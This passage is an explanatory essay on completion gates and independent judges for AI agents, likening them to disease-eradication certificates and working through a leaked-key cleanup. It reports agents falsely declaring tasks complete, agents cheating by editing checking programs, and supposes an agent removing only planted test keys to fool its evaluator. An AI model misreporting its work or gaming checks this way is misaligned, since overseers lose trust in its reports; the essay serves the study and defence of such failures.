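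Liu first tested the checks on saved snapshots of 36 tasks. Each task had one correct snapshot and eight with a deliberate fault, such as a missing answer or a forged reference to a receipt. The program approved none of the 288 faulty snapshots. An existing checker that Liu calls the critic core approved 252, or seven of the eight for every task. Neither rejected any correct snapshot. A language model that read the full record approved only 56 faulty snapshots but also did not approve 18 of the 36 correct ones.

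Liu acknowledges that this comparison favours the new method, because the faults matched what its checks were designed to catch. With the check for missing answers switched off, all 36 snapshots with that fault passed. The study therefore shows that the checks work as intended, but it doesn't show how well they catch faults nobody anticipated.

In a second study, agents could continue working after a rejection. The main analysis covered 22 new tasks, each run three times from an unfinished starting point. Agents stopped too early in none of the 66 runs under the new method, compared with 40 of 66 under a fuller version of the existing checker. Including runs from a finished starting point, agents reached a properly supported answer in 97 of 132 runs under the new method and 92 of 132 under the fuller checker. On average, each run under the new method took 0.9 more turns, used 4,653 more tokens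 and cost about a quarter of a US cent more.

By the rule of three, no failures in 66 independent runs would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 4.5%. But these runs repeated only 22 tasks, so a more cautious limit is about 14%.

### Support in the record and truth about the world

As Liu states, a valid certificate shows that the recorded evidence supports the answer only if the contract is adequate and the ledger is accurate. If the contract leaves out a requirement, the program will not detect the omission. The codes can reveal that someone changed a record, but not that the record was false from the start. If the shop entered the wrong sales figure in its database, the agent can get a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

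The limit matters more when the goal is that nothing remains. A receipt can show that a search ran and returned an empty list, but not that it covered every place where something could be. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models recognise this difference. For example, a complete index of a conference's main-track papers can't rule out a paper with a certain title in another track. The models often treated partial lists as complete.

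*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) makes search coverage part of an agent's score. An agent that claims something does not exist must have searched a declared list of places, and it loses marks for skipping them even if the claim is true. Flynt also describes an answer that two language-model judges scored at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

### Other completion gates

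In *Goal-Autopilot*, Deng (2026) has a model translate a goal into steps, each with a check that software can run. The system can declare success only after every check has passed. Deng proves that it will never declare success falsely if three assumptions hold: no check passes wrongly, the system cannot declare success any other way, and the checks together cover the whole goal.

The last assumption is the hardest to guarantee. In an early test, the goal was to create a file called hello.py, but the model wrote checks for hellopy.py, so the agent passed every check without achieving the goal. Deng then added an audit that rejects plans with such mismatches.

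In 1,050 runs, the system falsely declared success 0.95% of the time, compared with 25.05% for a similar system without compulsory checks. The rate was low mostly because the audit usually rejected the plan before the agent did anything, which happened in 866 of the 928 runs that stalled. When the system did declare success, it was wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 47% for the other system. In 750 attempts to fix real software bugs, Deng's system fixed none, and all five of its declarations of success were false.

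Deng argues that an honest stall is easier to recover from than a false success, which is reasonable when nobody is supervising the agent. But all ten false declarations came from the strongest of the three models tested, probably because only its wrong answers were plausible enough to pass the checks. Checks that work on weaker models may fail on stronger ones.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested agents on a task much closer to eradication. They told agents to delete a file from every site of a shared storage service, where changes take time to spread between sites. A separate program inspected the sites every three seconds for 30 seconds, and the agents couldn't see its results.

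Without the gate, 16 of 56 deletions missed the 30-second deadline, and the agents reported 12 of these as complete. In every such case, the agent had checked the service after deleting the file. A single independent check at the time of the report would still have passed nine of the 16, though some of those may have been late rather than incomplete. With the gate, all 50 deletions were verified as complete, and later observations contradicted none of them. In the companion file-copying task, the gate raised costs by 5–17% for the two models whose costs the researchers could measure.

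In an eradication campaign, a clean result has to last for at least the full waiting period. The agent's 30 seconds are a time limit, and the gate passes at the first satisfactory observation. Only the researchers' later observations tested whether the file stayed gone.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits each task among a manager that assigns the work, a worker that does it and an inspector that examines the computer afterwards. The inspector can't change anything, and it looks for unwanted changes as well as unfinished work. On one benchmark, this arrangement raised the share of tasks completed by the model Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7%. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) also separates the worker from a read-only verifier, which rejects doubtful claims. The design includes a way to undo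 work, but the paper's records contain no real case of its use.

### Testing the checks themselves

Any completion check can wrongly approve unfinished work, and the people who rely on it may never notice. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often this happens by planting defects in finished work, much as smallpox staff used old scars and chickenpox to test their searches. Their paper, *Bounded Loops*, reports 47 faults in checks that had already passed review.

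One check meant to catch invented legal citations searched only for citations to law reports on a known list, so it never examined citations to any other report. Another check confirmed that a company's debits equalled its credits, which an agent could achieve by deleting every transaction.

After repairs, the checks wrongly approved none of 171 defective pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues then planted new kinds of defect without changing the checks, and the checks approved 14 of 60, or 23.3%. The earlier result had shown only that the checks could catch the defects used to repair them. Even a tested detector needs new test cases from time to time, preferably from someone who didn't design the detector.

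Between them, these systems have early versions of most parts of an eradication certificate.

| Part | Example from a campaign | Closest feature in these systems | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested detector | Chickenpox as a test of smallpox surveillance | Planted defects | A test for each new kind of search |
| Waiting period | Two years without a smallpox case | Researchers' observations after approval | A minimum time in the stopping rule itself |
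| Independent judge | International commissions | Separate programs and read-only inspectors | Evidence that the judge makes different mistakes |
| Inventory of what the work left behind | Vaccine virus and laboratory stocks | Inspection for unwanted changes | A full list of accounts, scripts and sub-agents |
| Plan for withdrawal | Ending routine vaccination | Discarding the worker's context after each round | Removal of the agent's access in a safe order |
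| Reopening rule | Investigating rumours of smallpox | Repeating a finished step during the same run | A trigger that works after the run ends |

### One access key, six requirements

Suppose a company has leaked an access key, a string of characters that lets software log in to its cloud service. The company disables the key, then tells an agent to remove every copy from its systems. Disabling the key has removed most of the danger, but programs that still contain it will fail, and an administrator might reactivate it by mistake.

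Before the search begins, staff should list the places it must cover, such as code and its earlier versions, chat messages, build logs, laptops and backups. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) explains that no single receipt can show that a set of results is complete, so someone must define the set before seeing the results. The agent can suggest additions to the list but shouldn't be able to remove anything. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails, so a backup that the scanner can't open should count as unread rather than clean.

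To test the scanner, security staff plant 50 harmless keys of the same format in old code, archives, screenshots and other likely places, without telling the agent where they are. If the scanner finds 45, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, although with so few test keys the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a real copy remains after the agent's first round of deletions. Two clean sweeps, each with a sensitivity of 0.9, lower that chance to

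0.3 × 0.1² / (0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7) ≈ 0.4%.

The second sweep should use a different method, because repeating the same search on unchanged files would miss the same copies. Unreadable backups make the result less reliable, because a search can't check them.

| Conditions for two clean sweeps | Chance that a copy remains |
|---|---|
| Independent sweeps, everything readable | 0.4% |
| The same, but with a sensitivity of 79% | 1.9% |
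| Second sweep only repeats the first | 4.1% |
| Independent sweeps, a tenth of possible copies in unreadable backups | 4.5% |
| Repeated sweep and unreadable backups | 7.5% |

If the sweeps are independent and the agent cannot read the backups, the chance cannot fall below about 4.1%, however many sweeps the agent makes. The company can lower it by restoring and searching the backups, deleting them, or waiting for them to expire.

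A waiting period between sweeps is useful because copies of the key can reappear. A laptop that was offline during the first sweep may reconnect and upload an old file, and a monthly job may write the key to a new log. If laptops reconnect within two weeks and the slowest job runs once a month, the company could wait five weeks between sweeps. The agent doesn't need to run in the meantime.

The judge should have its own access to the company's systems and choose which places to inspect. Like a smallpox commission, it should either accept the claim of completion or list the evidence it would need to accept it. The judge could combine an ordinary program with a language model. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if both must approve, adding the model can't increase wrong approvals, though it can increase wrong refusals.

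The judge that verifies completion also needs testing. *RUIBench* (2026) reports that agents controlling robots often claim success after failing. A fresh model, shown only the final images that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of the false claims by Claude Code and 80.9% of those by Codex.

The list of remaining copies starts with the agent's own files, because typing the key into a search command leaves new copies in the command history and the conversation record. A safer scanner would extract every string in the format of an access key, hash each one and compare it with the hash of the leaked key, so that the key itself never appears in a command.

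Besides the planted test keys, the inventory should cover the agent's scripts, temporary files, scheduled jobs, accounts and access permissions. It should also cover any sub-agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work, because one may still be copying files after the main agent reports that it has finished. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's goal mode postpones its evaluation while a sub-agent or background command is running. But it doesn't list what they leave behind. The company should compile the inventory from its own system logs, since the agent's own record of what it created may be incomplete.

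The agent's withdrawal needs a plan because the agent must have permission to read almost every file and delete many of them. With the key revoked, that access is probably more dangerous than the remaining copies. Staff could remove delete permission after the first round and read permission after the final sweep, then close the agent's accounts. A small read-only scanner should be running by then.

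The company may also want to keep the deleted files for a while in case the agent removed something important. These files contain the key, so they are a remaining stock, like the smallpox virus kept in laboratories. They need one secure location and a destruction date.

To reopen the work, the company needs the same arrangements as for a leaked password, and it can also use a match from the remaining scanner as a signal. Someone would have to set the goal again, because Claude Code does not restore an achieved goal when a user resumes an old session.

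Reopening finished work also needs a limit. One step might remove a key from a settings file while another restores the file from an old template that still contains it, and the two could keep undoing each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that this cycle can continue forever if each step has its own limit, but that a single limit on repairs for the whole run ends it.

The judge could certify that two sweeps five weeks apart found no copy, that the scanner found 45 of 50 test keys, that some backups remain unread, and that there is about a 4.5% chance that a copy survives. For a revoked key, the company could reasonably accept that risk. If the key still worked and the company couldn't revoke it, searching the backups would probably be worth the money.

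### Where the comparison with eradication breaks down

Software is in some ways much easier to search than a country. A program can list every file in a closed system, freeze the system while it checks, and compare files exactly. If every file is readable and nothing can enter from outside, one complete search with a reliable test is enough, without a waiting period. A software search can also be rerun, unlike an epidemic. The company could copy the whole system, hide a known number of keys in it, and run the agent a hundred times to see how often it stops too early.

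Whether a check is complete still depends on what counts as part of the system. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) points out that reading an entire record doesn't show that the record captured everything that happened. A scan of every company server wouldn't find a key that an employee copied to a personal phone.

Stored data can also be harder to detect than a virus. Poliovirus survives only by infecting new people, whom surveillance may detect, but a file can sit unopened in an archive for ten years and still contain a perfect copy of the key. A year without detections is therefore much weaker evidence that the files are gone than that polio is gone. Searchers have to find the files directly, as they would seeds in the soil or a forgotten vial in a freezer.

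Unlike a virus, an agent might mislead its evaluator on purpose, and one that values approval has a reason to. For example, it could recognise the planted keys and remove only those, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. The nearest parallel in the eradication campaigns is the local officials who concealed smallpox cases to avoid punishment.

Most of the evidence for completion gates concerns honest mistakes. Orzechowski and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their study, and Liu's guarantee depends on recording software that the agent cannot corrupt. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested agents that tried to cheat, and their system refused to run a check after an agent had edited the checking program. That protects against tampering, but it can't help if an unedited program checks in the wrong place.

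An evaluator can also fail without any deception if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent overlooks keys written in an unusual encoding, another copy of the same model may overlook them too, even with a fresh context. Suppose the agent's review and the evaluator each miss 20% of errors. About 4% of errors will get past both if their misses are independent, but 20% will if they miss the same ones.

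Ma and colleagues used the same model for the worker and the inspector in their main experiments. OpenHands, whose coding agent has its own goal mode, recommends a separate instance for the judge but lets that instance use the same model as the worker. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that giving the worker and the checker separate powers doesn't show that their errors are unrelated.

A model from another developer may help, though similar training data could give it some of the same weaknesses. The company can measure the overlap by giving both models the same planted failures and counting how many they both miss. If the overlap is large, the company would do better to spend its money on a different kind of check, such as an ordinary program or a person who inspects a random sample.
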